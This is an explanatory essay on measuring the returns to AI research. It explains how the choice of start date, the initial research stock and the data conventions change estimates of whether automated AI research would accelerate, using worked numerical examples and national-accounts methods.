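# Cumulative research stocks: how starting values change estimates of the returns to AI research

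## Research flow, research stock and the returns measured from them

AI companies use AI systems for a growing share of the work of building better ones. Economists and forecasters study whether this loop would speed itself up using models that depend heavily on the returns to research (r), the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research behind it doubles. Efficiency (A) is how much less compute, meaning computer processing, a given result takes than it took at some reference date. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest one simple measure, the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is about nine and a half doublings of efficiency, or roughly one every nine months.

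Doublings of research are harder to count because the quantity that doubles is a running total. Yearly data on AI research begin partway through the field's history, so calculating the total requires an estimate of all the research done before then.

### Why the threshold sits at 1

In the simplest version of the loop, AI systems do all the research and the compute they run on stays fixed. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, sets research effort equal to compute multiplied by efficiency. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling may also take more work than the last. Progress accelerates if the number of researchers grows faster than the work needed for each doubling, and slows down if it grows more slowly. Epoch AI calls these outcomes "foom" and "fizzle",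 terms it takes from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts numbers on this with a toy model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. There is one AI researcher at the start, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, then, the hardware holds two AI researchers. Suppose each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling needs six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third needs eighteen, which four researchers write in four and a half. Progress is slowing. Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers. The second needs three, and two researchers finish them in a month and a half. Every doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and on paper efficiency becomes infinite at month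 eight. (Physical limits would intervene before then.)

The dividing line between efficiency doublings that get faster and ones that get slower is r = 1, where the work doubles with each doubling of efficiency. If the work triples each time, one doubling of efficiency takes 1.58 doublings of work, so r is 1/1.58, or about 0.63. If the work grows by half each time, r is about 1.71. In this toy model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so at r = 0.7 each takes about 35% longer than the last.

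The threshold for accelerating progress is exactly 1 only because this loop is so simple. Epoch AI acknowledges that its version overstates the case for acceleration if progress also depends on experiments, because fixed compute limits their number. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives thinking work and experimental compute weights of one half each in its central case. Doubling the number of AI researchers then counts as only half a doubling of research input, and the returns to that combined input must exceed 2 before progress speeds up. The paper includes the weight in its own r, which keeps its threshold at 1, so its r isn't directly comparable with estimates that leave the weight out.

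The kind of efficiency also matters. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that gains in training efficiency yield more capable systems rather than more of them, and there is no settled way to convert between the two. Cunningham and colleagues address this by multiplying r by two factors: how strongly capabilities respond to efficiency, and how strongly research effort responds to capabilities. Acceleration then requires the product to exceed 1, and a 20% error in r produces a 20% error in that product.

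### Flow and stock

Someone learning to type practises two hours a week, which is a flow, an amount per unit of time. After fifty weeks the learner has practised for a hundred hours, which is a stock, an accumulated amount. Typing speed, which corresponds to efficiency in this analogy, depends much more on the hundred hours than on whether this week's practice lasted two hours or four. If the learner moves up to four hours a week, the flow doubles at once, but the stock takes another twenty-five weeks to double. A teacher who starts a log at zero in week 51 will record the flow correctly but understate the stock by a hundred hours.

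The research flow (I) is research input per unit of time, such as researcher-years per year. The research stock (K) is all research input up to a given date, including input from before the data begin. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) justify using the stock by noting that doubling the research workforce overnight does not double the level of technology overnight, because today's technology depends on all the effort so far. They count 200 people working for a year as twice as much cumulative input as 100 people working for a year.

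Forethought compares doublings of cumulative research with doublings of efficiency, rather than researcher-years with points of efficiency. Its reasoning is that people find the easier ideas first, and that each idea improves software by some proportion rather than a fixed amount. New ideas arriving at a steady rate would then make efficiency grow exponentially, but keeping that rate steady takes ever more work. The supporting evidence comes mostly from analogies with other technologies. Over decades, solar panels and transistors have become cheaper by a fairly regular percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Those curves track units manufactured, not research, and Forethought admits that this is one of the places where a mistaken assumption could overturn its analysis.

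### The Jones law

The Jones law ties flow and efficiency together. The economist Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to describe productivity across a whole economy, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The left side is the proportional growth rate of efficiency, for example 0.9 per year. On the right, θ is a constant whose value depends on the units, so counting researchers in thousands instead of individually changes only θ.

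The parallel-research exponent (λ) determines how much progress speeds up when more research is done at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth. If λ is 0.6, the value in Davidson and Houlden's central case, doubling the number of researchers multiplies growth by about 1.5, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

The difficulty exponent (β) governs how fast further gains get harder as efficiency (A) rises. With β = 1, the same team achieves half the growth rate once efficiency has doubled. With β = 0, gains get no harder, and a team of constant size keeps efficiency growing at a constant rate. The historical record fits β = 0 badly. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping Moore's law going, with chip density doubling about every two years, had come to require more than 18 times as many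 researchers as in the early 1970s. If growth holds steady while research input (I) rises 18-fold, A^(−β) must have fallen to offset the increase.

The returns to research r equal λ/β. In the closed loop, research flow I is proportional to efficiency A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). The growth rate therefore rises with A if λ is larger than β, which is the same as r being above 1. Some papers write φ for 1 − β, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the equivalent threshold φ + λ > 1 for the case where thinking work can readily replace compute.

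The ratio r = λ/β determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but how quickly it does so depends on the difference λ − β. In the worked example in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* the difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. A field with λ = 1 and β = 0.5 has the same r as one with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, but its growth accelerates faster because the difference is 0.5 rather than 0.25.

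### From the law to a stock

The Jones law contains no stock. One appears when the law is added up over time, and the algebra is short. Write the law as a rate of change, dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × I^λ, and move the A terms to the left:

A^(β−1) × dA/dt = θ × I^λ

By the chain rule, the left side is the rate of change of A^β divided by β. Multiplying through by β gives

d(A^β)/dt = βθ × I^λ

so A^β climbs at a pace set by the research flow alone. Adding up from the start date, time 0, to a later date T gives

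A(T)^β = A(0)^β + βθ × (I^λ accumulated from 0 to T)

Take λ = 1 for the moment, so that the accumulated term is plain researcher-years. The term A(0)^β enters the sum exactly as a lump of earlier research would. Dividing it by βθ turns it into researcher-years, and that amount is the initial stock, K(0). Add to it the research since the start date and the result is K(T), with A(T)^β = βθ × K(T). Efficiency is therefore a power of the stock. In logarithms,

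log A = (1/β) × log K + a constant

and the slope of log efficiency on log stock is 1/β, which is r when λ is 1. The straight line exists only if K includes K(0).

The table below counts the papers in Forethought's toy model both from zero and with a few earlier papers added, to show how much the starting value matters.

| Efficiency | Slowing case, papers since the start | Slowing case, plus 1 earlier paper | Accelerating case, papers since the start | Accelerating case, plus 4 earlier papers |
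|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| 8 | 26 | 27 | 9.5 | 13.5 |

With one earlier paper, the research stock in the slowing case runs 1, 3, 9, 27, tripling with each doubling of efficiency. With four earlier papers, the stock in the accelerating case grows by half with each doubling. Counting from zero gives no steady ratio in either case. In the accelerating case, the papers since the start go from 2 to 5 while efficiency goes from 2 to 4. That is 1.32 doublings of papers for one of efficiency, an apparent r of 0.76. The actual r is 1.71, so someone who counted from zero would wrongly forecast slowing progress.

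K(0) is best understood as the amount of research that, under the law, would have produced the efficiency observed at the start date. It equals the research people actually did only if the law held, with the same exponents, all the way back to a time when efficiency was close to zero. Erdil and colleagues consider the limit in which the start date recedes into the distant past, but conclude that it is of little practical use because few fields can have kept the same parameters for so long.

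When λ is below 1, the sum accumulates I^λ instead of I. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which integrates the law in the same way, calls this total cumulative research net of duplication. The slope of log efficiency on this total is still 1/β, and r is λ times the slope. The paper also derives the feedback threshold directly from this total. Once AI does the research, each 1% added to the total changes the growth rate of efficiency by r − 1 percent, which is a 0.2% increase at r = 1.2 and a 0.2% decrease at r = 0.8.

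### Doubling the stock and doubling the researchers

Much of the writing on this subject defines r using the research stock but measures it using the flow. Davidson and Houlden ask how many times software doubles when cumulative research inputs double, but propose to answer by looking at how many times it has doubled each time the number of human researchers doubled. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill carefully explain why cumulative inputs are the right measure, but a few pages later they ask what happens when the researcher population doubles. Forum discussions make the same substitution, usually without comment.

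The two measures agree under balanced growth, when flow, stock and efficiency all grow at steady exponential rates. If research flow has been growing at a constant rate for long enough, the stock grows at that rate too, so both double in the same time. Under the Jones law, the growth rate of efficiency changes at a proportional rate of λ times the growth rate of I minus β times the growth rate of A. This change is zero under balanced growth, so r, the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of I, equals λ/β. A footnote in the paper by Davidson and colleagues also defines r as the ratio of two exponential growth rates, which may be why switching between the measures looks harmless.

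Away from balanced growth, the research population and the research stock can grow at different rates, so using population growth in place of stock growth can give a wrong estimate of r. Suppose a new field has 100 researchers who work for ten years and build up a stock of 1,000 researcher-years, and the field then hires another 100. A year later the population has doubled, but the stock has grown from 1,000 to 1,200, about a quarter of a doubling. If the true r is 1, efficiency has also risen by 20%, and dividing its quarter of a doubling by the population's full doubling gives an estimate of 0.26. If the field had instead stayed at 100 people for ten more years, stock and efficiency would both have doubled with no change in population, and the ratio would be undefined because its denominator would be zero.

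AI research may well be leaving balanced growth now. Cunningham and colleagues use the ratio of growth rates and defend it by pointing to the smooth historical pace of algorithmic progress, but they do not expect it to hold if AI starts to speed up AI research. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference, meaning AI models working on the company's own code, had grown 100-fold in six months. A research flow that includes that work is unlikely to have grown at a steady rate.

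Before estimating r from yearly data, an analyst has to decide what to count as research flow and what λ to use. The analyst also has to choose a start date and a value for the research done before it, and decide whether old research loses its usefulness and how long new research takes to affect efficiency.

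## Turning yearly research data into a stock

Statistical agencies use the perpetual inventory method to turn yearly investment into an estimate of the value of a country's buildings and machinery. The method adds each year's investment to a running total and subtracts whatever has worn out or gone out of use. *Perpetual inventory method* (Dey-Chowdhury, 2008) explains how Britain's Office for National Statistics does this. The method mainly requires a series of investment at constant prices. A research stock needs an equivalent series, in units that are comparable from year to year. Analysts of AI research have to piece one together from headcounts, accounts and surveys.

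An invented field helps to show what each step does to the numbers. Its research flow starts at 100 researcher-years per year and grows at a continuous 20% a year, so after t years it is 100 × e^(0.2t). Efficiency grows at a continuous 30% a year. Both rates held long before the data begin, so r is 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. The data cover only five years, in which the flow rises from 100 to 272 and efficiency rises about 4.5-fold. The research done in that time is the area under the flow curve:

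(100 / 0.2) × (e^(0.2 × 5) − 1) = 500 × 1.718 ≈ 859 researcher-years

Nobody sees that curve in practice.

### Putting the flow in real units

Headcounts are the simplest source. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 and takes their staff numbers from the data provider PitchBook, which has a figure about once a year. Those figures include operations and product staff as well as researchers and engineers. This doesn't affect the growth rate if the research share stays constant, because multiplying every year's flow by the same factor leaves its growth unchanged. But the share may change when a company starts selling products. Suppose researchers make up 80% of the invented field's staff at the start and 60% at the end. If headcount grows at 20%, the research flow grows at about 14%, and dividing efficiency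 growth by the lower figure gives an r of about 2.1.

The estimate of r also depends on how broadly the field is defined. For chess engines, Erdil and colleagues see a case both for counting only the people on leading engine projects and for counting everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from a lower base, and this faster growth lowers the estimate of r.

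Research spending covers inputs that headcounts miss, but an analyst has to convert it into a real quantity. Bloom and colleagues divide it by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, which they call the "effective" number. It can diverge from the actual number over time. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, find that US research employment grew 2.1% a year from 1968 to 2019, while spending divided by the research wage grew 2.45%. The difference compounds to about a fifth over the whole period.

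The choice of wage also affects the estimate. The average graduate may become less able as more people go to college, so the college wage may understate pay growth for a graduate of constant ability. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, therefore repeat their calculations with a wage that grows one percentage point faster each year. The same spending then hires fewer extra researchers, so each doubling of research must have achieved more. For the US economy as a whole, β falls from about 3.1 in the main analysis to 2.5, which raises r from 0.32 to 0.40 if λ = 1.

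AI research is harder to deflate because so much of the money goes on compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that no ready-made price index fits, since compute gets cheaper quickly and wages do not. They propose averaging the growth rates of researchers, experimental compute and inference compute (the compute used to run AI models, in this case as research workers), weighting each by its share of spending. Deflating total spending by an index of the same input prices gives the same growth rate. For example, suppose a company splits its budget equally between staff and compute, and its spending rises 50% while wages rise 5% and compute prices fall 30%. It has bought about 75% more research input, but dividing spending by the wage alone would show a rise of only 43%. Data on real companies' spending shares are mostly missing, and Cunningham and colleagues found none on the inference share.

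Growiec and colleagues, like some other economists, use "R&D capital" to mean the equipment that researchers work with, such as computing facilities and the Very Large Telescope. It is easy to confuse with a research stock because they build their total with the perpetual inventory method and label it K. But in their equation, equipment and researchers together produce this year's ideas, so the equipment belongs on the flow side of the Jones law, as do an AI company's chips. The research stock meant here is accumulated research effort, whatever mix of people and machines supplied it. R&D capital and the research stock can grow at quite different rates. In the US data, R&D capital grew 3.4% a year, well ahead of research employment.

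### Filling gaps

Surveys skip years, so analysts have to estimate the missing values. Bloom and colleagues have data on how private seed research was divided among crops for only eight years between 1960 and 2001, and they interpolate linearly between those years. This is reasonable for shares that change slowly, but it overestimates a total that grows exponentially. An analyst who knew only the first and last flows of the invented field, 100 and 272, and joined them with a straight line would count 930 researcher-years instead of 859, or 8% too many. Interpolating the logarithm of the flow gives exactly 859, because the logarithm rises in a straight line.

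Carrying the last known figure forward causes the opposite error. In the invented field, repeating year 2's total in year 3 would undercount that year's 165 researcher-years by 30. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* carries training compute forward when a company releases no major model in a year. It then sets research compute at a third of training compute in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024.

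### Dating each year's research

A headcount describes a single day, so the analyst has to convert it into a year's work. Using each year's starting headcount for the whole year gives 776 researcher-years over the five years, while using the year-end headcount gives 948. Mid-year headcounts give 858, and averaging the headcounts at the start and end of each year gives 862, both close to the true total.

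Using a single month's headcount to measure a year's research causes larger errors when growth is faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a baseline continuous growth rate of 0.86 for staff at frontier AI companies, which is about 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, a January headcount understates the year's research by 37% and a December one overstates it by 49%.

Efficiency figures have dates too, often the day a model came out. Suppose the analyst knows efficiency at the middle of each year but has only yearly totals for research. The analyst then has to choose how much of the current year's total to count towards the stock by mid-year. The table shows the research since the data began, in researcher-years, under three conventions for this choice.

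| Middle of year | Research done in that year | Whole year counts from its start | Half counts by mid-year | Whole year counts at its end | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 111 | 55 | 0 | 53 |
| 2 | 135 | 246 | 178 | 111 | 175 |
| 3 | 165 | 411 | 328 | 246 | 324 |
| 4 | 202 | 613 | 512 | 411 | 507 |
| 5 | 246 | 859 | 736 | 613 | 730 |

Between years 1 and 2, the total grows 2.2-fold under the start-of-year convention and 3.2-fold when half of each year's research counts toward that year's total. Under the year-end convention, the total in year 1 is zero, which has no logarithm, so the analyst loses one of only five observations. By year 5 the annual growth rates are closer, at 40% for start-of-year, 44% for half-year and 49% for year-end.

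All these columns leave out the research done before the data begin. Under balanced growth that research was worth 500 researcher-years. Adding 500 to every entry makes each column grow by 22% a year, so the convention changes the level of the stock but not the slope. Misreading headcounts still changes r after this correction, because it rescales the flow but not the 500. Start-of-year figures give an r of 1.60 and year-end figures give 1.41.

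The research and efficiency data should also cover the same years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that its staff growth rate comes largely from the years since late 2022, while its main efficiency measure covers April 2024 to November 2025.

### Adding up I or I^λ

The Jones law accumulates I^λ, but many analysts add up plain researcher-years. Under balanced growth, plotting efficiency against either total in logarithms gives a straight line, but the slopes differ. In the invented field, efficiency grows at 30% a year and λ is assumed to be 0.6. The plain total grows at 20% a year, so the slope is 30%/20% = 1.5, which is λ/β. The total of I^0.6 grows at only 12% a year, so the slope is 30%/12% = 2.5, which is 1/β.

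So two analysts who use the same data and assume the same amount of duplicated work among researchers can report "returns" of 1.5 and 2.5. If efficiency had grown at 15% a year, their figures would have been 0.75 and 1.25, on opposite sides of the threshold for accelerating progress. Multiplying the larger figure by λ makes the two equal.

The totals also have different units. A hundred researchers raised to the power 0.6 is about 15.8, and the five years add up to 109 of these units, compared with 859 researcher-years. Adding an estimate of earlier research in researcher-years to a total of I^0.6 mixes the two scales, and a spreadsheet won't flag the error.

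Outside balanced growth, the slope on the plain total no longer equals λ/β, even though λ and β stay the same. In a field whose staff never changes, I and I^λ stay in fixed proportion, so their totals double together and both slopes are 1/β, or 2.5 here. If the invented field suddenly doubled its staff, the plain total would speed up more than the total of I^0.6, and its slope would start at about 1.1. Summing I^λ and multiplying the slope by λ gives 1.5 in every case, provided the analyst has the right λ. The analyst can't estimate λ from a smooth series, because under balanced growth every value fits equally well.

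### Flows that come in bursts

Raising a yearly average to the power λ gives a different result from raising the number for each part of the year to λ and then averaging. Suppose λ is 0.6, and 50 researchers work in the first half of a year and 150 in the second. The average is 100, and 100^0.6 is 15.8. Averaging 50^0.6 and 150^0.6 gives 15.3, about 3% less, because the extra duplication in the second half outweighs the reduction in the first.

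Erdil and colleagues handle this with an integral norm of the flow:

I_λ(t₁, t₂) = (I^λ accumulated from t₁ to t₂)^(1/λ)

Over a single year, this is the constant flow that would have produced the same progress. For the uneven year above it is about 95 researchers instead of 100. They also give an approximate correction for anyone who has only the average. The average raised to the power λ should be multiplied by

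1 + (λ(λ − 1)/2) × (variance of the flow / square of its mean)

In the example the variance is a quarter of the squared mean, so the factor is 1 − 0.12 × 0.25, or 0.97.

The correction hardly matters when research grows steadily. In the invented field, it is about 0.04% within a single year, and even averaging all five years together overstates the total by only 1%. It matters when research is concentrated in part of the year. If 400 people did the whole year's research in three months, the sum of I^0.6 would be 43% lower than a calculation from the yearly average. Monthly or quarterly data would probably show more of this unevenness in research compute than in headcounts, because a company can redirect compute from one project to another in days.

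### Breaks in the series

Long series usually combine several sources, which rarely agree. For public research on crops, Bloom and colleagues had one set of figures for 1993 to 2015 and another for 1969, 1984 and 1997. In 1997, the only year in both sets, the newer figures were close to 60% of the older ones for all four crops, so Bloom and colleagues multiplied the older figures by that ratio. Without this adjustment, the change of source alone would have appeared as a drop of about 40% in research spending. The adjustment assumes that the 1997 ratio also held in 1969, which a single overlapping year cannot confirm.

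A break in the yearly data affects the stock in every later year. The table below applies three breaks to the invented field, with efficiency growing as before and the earlier research still worth 500 researcher-years. Each r is the number of doublings of efficiency over the five years divided by the number of doublings of the stock.

| What happens | Researcher-years in the data | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|
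| No break | 859 | 1.50 |
| From year 4, a new survey finds only 60% of researchers | 680 | 1.75 |
| From year 4, a wider definition of "researcher" adds 25% | 971 | 1.39 |
| AI does unrecorded work equal to 10% of the human flow in year 4 and 50% in year 5 | 859 (true total 1,003) | 1.50 (true r 1.36) |

If a survey misses some researchers, the same efficiency gains appear to have taken less research, so the estimate of r rises. Switching to a wider definition lowers the estimate, even if the new definition is better. The remedy is to apply one definition to every year, or to splice the series at a year that both definitions cover.

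If AI systems do a growing part of the research but only humans are counted, the estimate of r comes out too high, and the headcount series shows no break to reveal the problem. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* assumes that AI systems did no research before 2025. It calls this "very defensible" up to 2023 and borderline for 2024, and as a check it repeats its estimates without 2024. The assumption would be hard to defend for 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers estimated their own productivity gains from AI at between 1.4 and 2 times, and a report from Anthropic that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Neither figure converts directly into researcher-years, because people misjudge their own productivity and more code is not the same as more research. Stopping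 the series in 2023 avoids the problem but discards the most recent years of an already short record.

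## Choosing the start date and valuing earlier research

The invented field's stock included 500 researcher-years from before its data begin. Calculating that figure required knowing that research had always grown at 20% a year. Analysts rarely know this about a real field, so they have to choose a date from which to count research and assign a value to the research done before it.

### What a start date claims

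Fitting one value of r to all the years after a start date assumes that a single Jones law, with the same exponents, has held since then. This assumption does not cover earlier years, which affect the fit only through the initial stock K(0). K(0) need not equal the amount of research people actually did before the start date.

Suppose the invented field employed 100 people for ten years on methods it then abandoned, and switched to its present methods, with r = 1.5, on the day the data begin. Its staff had put in 1,000 researcher-years by then. But if 100 researchers are now raising efficiency by 30% a year, the law implies an initial stock of 500 researcher-years (derived below). An analyst who used all 1,000 would set the initial stock at twice its correct value, even though the count of past work was accurate.

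Erdil and colleagues doubt that many fields have kept the same parameters since the distant past, so they recommend a more recent reference date. It should still be early enough for A^β to have grown many times over by the first observation, so that research before the reference date is a small enough part of the stock to ignore. In the invented field, β is 2/3 if λ is 1, so A^β grows by 20% a year. A reference date ten years before the first observation leaves out 14% of the stock at that observation, and one fifteen years before leaves out 5%. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know how far back to go, because that depends on β, which the analyst has yet to estimate. If β were half as large, going back ten years would leave out 37%.

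For AI, the earliest candidate start date is the field's origin, which historians usually place at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. The research stock was then close to zero, so it does not need to be estimated. But for decades much of the work went into hand-written rules and logic, and one set of exponents is unlikely to fit both that work and the training of language models.

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field moved to large networks trained on graphics chips. Starting the analysis in 2012 limits it to one broad approach. Earlier research still had some value, since AlexNet's designers trained it with backpropagation, a method researchers had worked out by the 1980s.

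In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Starting in 2017 is attractive because efficiency measures such as the time to match GPT-2 compare one transformer with another. But a new design can also bring a sudden gain without changing the law of progress. Erdil and colleagues faced this problem with the chess engine Stockfish, whose efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added neural networks. They propose models of random progress that allow for jumps, so that one law can cover the years before and after. Starting in 2020 would have left them four of their eleven years of data.

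The remaining option is to start when the usable data begin. PitchBook's headcounts for AI companies begin in 2014 and the GPT-2 measure begins in 2019, but neither date marks a change in how research works.

The effect of these choices depends on how fast research grew. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites about 20,000 authors of machine-learning papers in 2019 and assumes roughly 50,000 AI researchers at the time of writing. These figures imply growth of about 15% a year, though authors and researchers are different groups and the second figure is a guess. Staff at frontier companies have recently grown much faster, at a continuous rate of 0.86 a year. The table shows the share of all research up to 2025 that would predate each start date if either rate had always held.

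| Start date | Share done earlier, at 15% growth | Share done earlier, at a rate of 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| 1956, the field's origins | almost none | almost none |
| 2012, deep learning | 14% | almost none |
| 2014, first company headcounts | 19% | almost none |
| 2017, the transformer | 29% | 0.1% |
| 2019, first GPT-2 comparison | 40% | 0.6% |

The reassuring figures in the right-hand column assume a growth rate that cannot have held for long. At that rate, a frontier workforce of 10,000 in 2025 would imply about ten people in 2017, when DeepMind alone employed hundreds. The middle column also understates the problem, because it shows the gap only in 2025. An analyst who started at 2012 and ignored earlier work would be missing 86% of the stock at the end of the first year and 14% by 2025, so the recorded stock would grow much faster than the true stock.

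*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that existing estimates of r come from a period in which compute grew rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to research may have depended on the extra compute. If compute stopped growing, the law that held in those years might not hold any longer. Choosing a different start date within the deep-learning era does not solve this problem.

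### Extending the series backwards

Old payrolls, annual reports and counts of paper authors can extend a research series back before regular data begin. Pionnier, Zinni and Baret (2023), in *Sensitivity of capital and MFP measurement to asset depreciation patterns*, advise statistical agencies to extend their investment series as far back as they can before assuming anything about past growth, and suggest old editions of the national accounts, population censuses and company accounts as sources. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) did something similar in 1994, when it published an experimental account that treated research and development (R&D) as investment. The regular surveys did not go back far enough to build a stock, so BEA relied mainly on outside studies that estimated R&D spending for selected earlier years.

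There is some evidence that a longer history helps. *Exploring the Relationship Between R&D and Productivity in French Manufacturing Firms* (Hall and Mairesse, 1995) found that more years of past R&D spending helped to predict firms' productivity growth. *Measuring the Returns to R&D* (Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen, 2009) cites two studies in which stocks built from longer series gave somewhat larger estimates of R&D's effect on output, but only when the researchers followed the same firms over time, not when they compared different firms.

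In the invented field, old records could greatly change the estimate of the initial stock. If 100 people had worked there for ten years before the data begin, the stock would be 1,000 researcher-years. If they had worked there for only two and a half years, it would be 250. Assuming unbroken growth of 20% a year gives 500. All three histories end with 100 researchers at the start date, so we cannot tell them apart from the research flow after that date.

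Analysts don't need records of all the earlier research. With 20% growth, the ten years before the start date account for 432 of the 500 researcher-years. If an analyst has records for those ten years and misjudges the remaining 68 researcher-years by a factor of two, the estimate will be 466 or 568. Misjudging all 500 by the same factor would give 250 or 1,000.

Only this method adds new information about the past, and it is probably the best use of an analyst's time where records exist. Its weakness is that it counts all the work people did, including work on methods the field later abandoned. For AI, the sources also change for earlier years, from company headcounts to paper authors, and the data would need to be spliced at each change.

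### Starting at zero

Adding up research only from the first year of data implicitly assumes that the stock was zero before then. Under the Jones law, a stock of zero means an efficiency of zero, but the efficiency index at the start date is 1. In the invented field, this method would put the stock at 111 instead of 611 at the end of year 1, and at 859 instead of 1,359 at the end of year 5. The stock would appear to grow almost eightfold in those four years, when the true stock a little more than doubled.

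A starting value of zero correctly counts a company's own researcher-years, since it had no staff before its founding, but it leaves out earlier research done elsewhere. A laboratory that opened in 2021 could read everything that universities and other companies had already published, and it used that knowledge in its first models. Its own researcher-years are therefore a poor measure of the research behind its efficiency, especially in its early years.

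Economists do set the starting stock to zero for assets that wear out quickly. The Penn World Table, a widely used set of international economic statistics, does this for computers and software. When Pionnier and colleagues applied that rule to US data starting in 1995, their estimate for these assets was 90% of the official figure by 2005, because only about 16% of the 1995 stock was still in use. If research never loses its value, an omitted stock of research does not shrink this way.

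### Assuming balanced growth

The usual method in economics is to assume that the flow had always grown at a constant rate g before the start date. Adding up a flow that shrinks steadily into the past gives

K(0) = I(0) / (g + δ)

where δ is the depreciation rate, the share of the stock that stops being useful each year. With δ at zero, the invented field gets 100/0.2 = 500. The stock-to-flow ratio, which is how many years of research at today's rate the stock is worth, is 1/(g + δ), or five years here. For a total of I^λ, the formula without depreciation becomes I(0)^λ / (λg), which gives 132 units when λ is 0.6.

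Published versions of the formula differ in ways that can cause spreadsheet errors. Pionnier and colleagues write K = I × (1 + g)/(g + δ) to get the stock at the end of the first year, including that year's investment. In the invented field their version gives 611, which is the same 500 plus the 111 researcher-years of year 1. Growth rates can also be continuous or yearly, and a continuous rate of 20% equals a yearly rate of 22.1%. The continuous rate belongs with the flow at an instant, and the yearly rate belongs with the yearly total. Mismatching them gives 452 (100 divided by 22.1%) or 554 (111 divided by 20%) instead of 500.

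It is harder to choose g, the growth rate of spending before the start date. Hall and colleagues report that researchers have used the later growth rate of R&D, the growth rate of output or capital, or an assumed 3% or 5%. With the 15% depreciation that is standard in that literature, choosing 3% or 5% makes little difference, since the starting stock equals 5.6 years of spending at 3% and 5 years at 5%. Without depreciation, it equals 33 years of spending at 3% and 20 years at 5%.

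Berlemann and Wesselhöft surveyed earlier work in *Estimating Aggregate Capital Stocks Using the Perpetual Inventory Method* (2014) and found that assumptions varied widely between studies. To keep one unusual year from determining the result, they fit a straight line to the logarithm of investment over the whole series, then take both the growth rate and the starting value of investment from that line. They explain this procedure in *Aggregate Capital Stock Estimations for 122 Countries* (2017).

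Fitting a line helps less in a short series. Suppose the invented field's first survey missed 30% of researchers, so that year 1 shows 77 researcher-years instead of 111. Using the recorded first year and the growth between it and year 5 gives an initial stock of 231. The fitted line gives 287, still far below 500, because one bad year among five lowers the start of the line. With twenty years of data, the fitted line would give 455. Berlemann and Wesselhöft include only countries with at least twenty observations, a condition no series on AI company staff could meet.

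Experience curves, which relate a product's cost to its cumulative production, raise the same difficulty. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, collected data on 51 products, mostly without records of the earliest output, and set each starting total to the first year's production divided by its growth rate. This adds less than three years of output at the first year's rate for solar panels, whose production grew by about 37% a year, and about 125 years for milk, whose production grew by 0.8% a year. They had to drop electric ranges because production had not grown and the formula would have divided by zero.

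Lafond and colleagues warn that the correction may not be meaningful for a given product. They also warn that a large correction raises the experience exponent, which plays the same role as r. Milk's exponent is 2.59, so its performance should improve sixfold each time cumulative production doubles. At the growth rate in their data, a doubling takes about a century.

Once they had set the starting totals this way, cumulative production grew at nearly the same rate as yearly production for most products. For transistors, the two rates were 58.2% and 58.5%. Starting a research stock at I(0)/g likewise makes it grow at g from the first day, so the estimated r will be close to the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of the flow, and the stock will add little information beyond those two rates.

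### What national accounts and firm surveys reveal

Pionnier and colleagues tested the balanced-growth formula on US data, which are unusually complete, with investment series going back to 1901. They pretended the series began in 1950, 1980 or 1995, estimated the initial stocks using the average growth rate over the next twenty years, and compared them with the official stocks. The table shows the estimated stock as a multiple of the official stock, so 1.0 is a perfect match.

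| Asset | At the start, series from 1950 | At the start, series from 1980 | At the start, series from 1995 | In 2005, series from 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwellings | 1.5 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Other buildings and structures | 2.7 | 2.3 | 59.0 | 37.1 |
| Transport equipment | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Other machinery and equipment | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Computers, software and artistic originals | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
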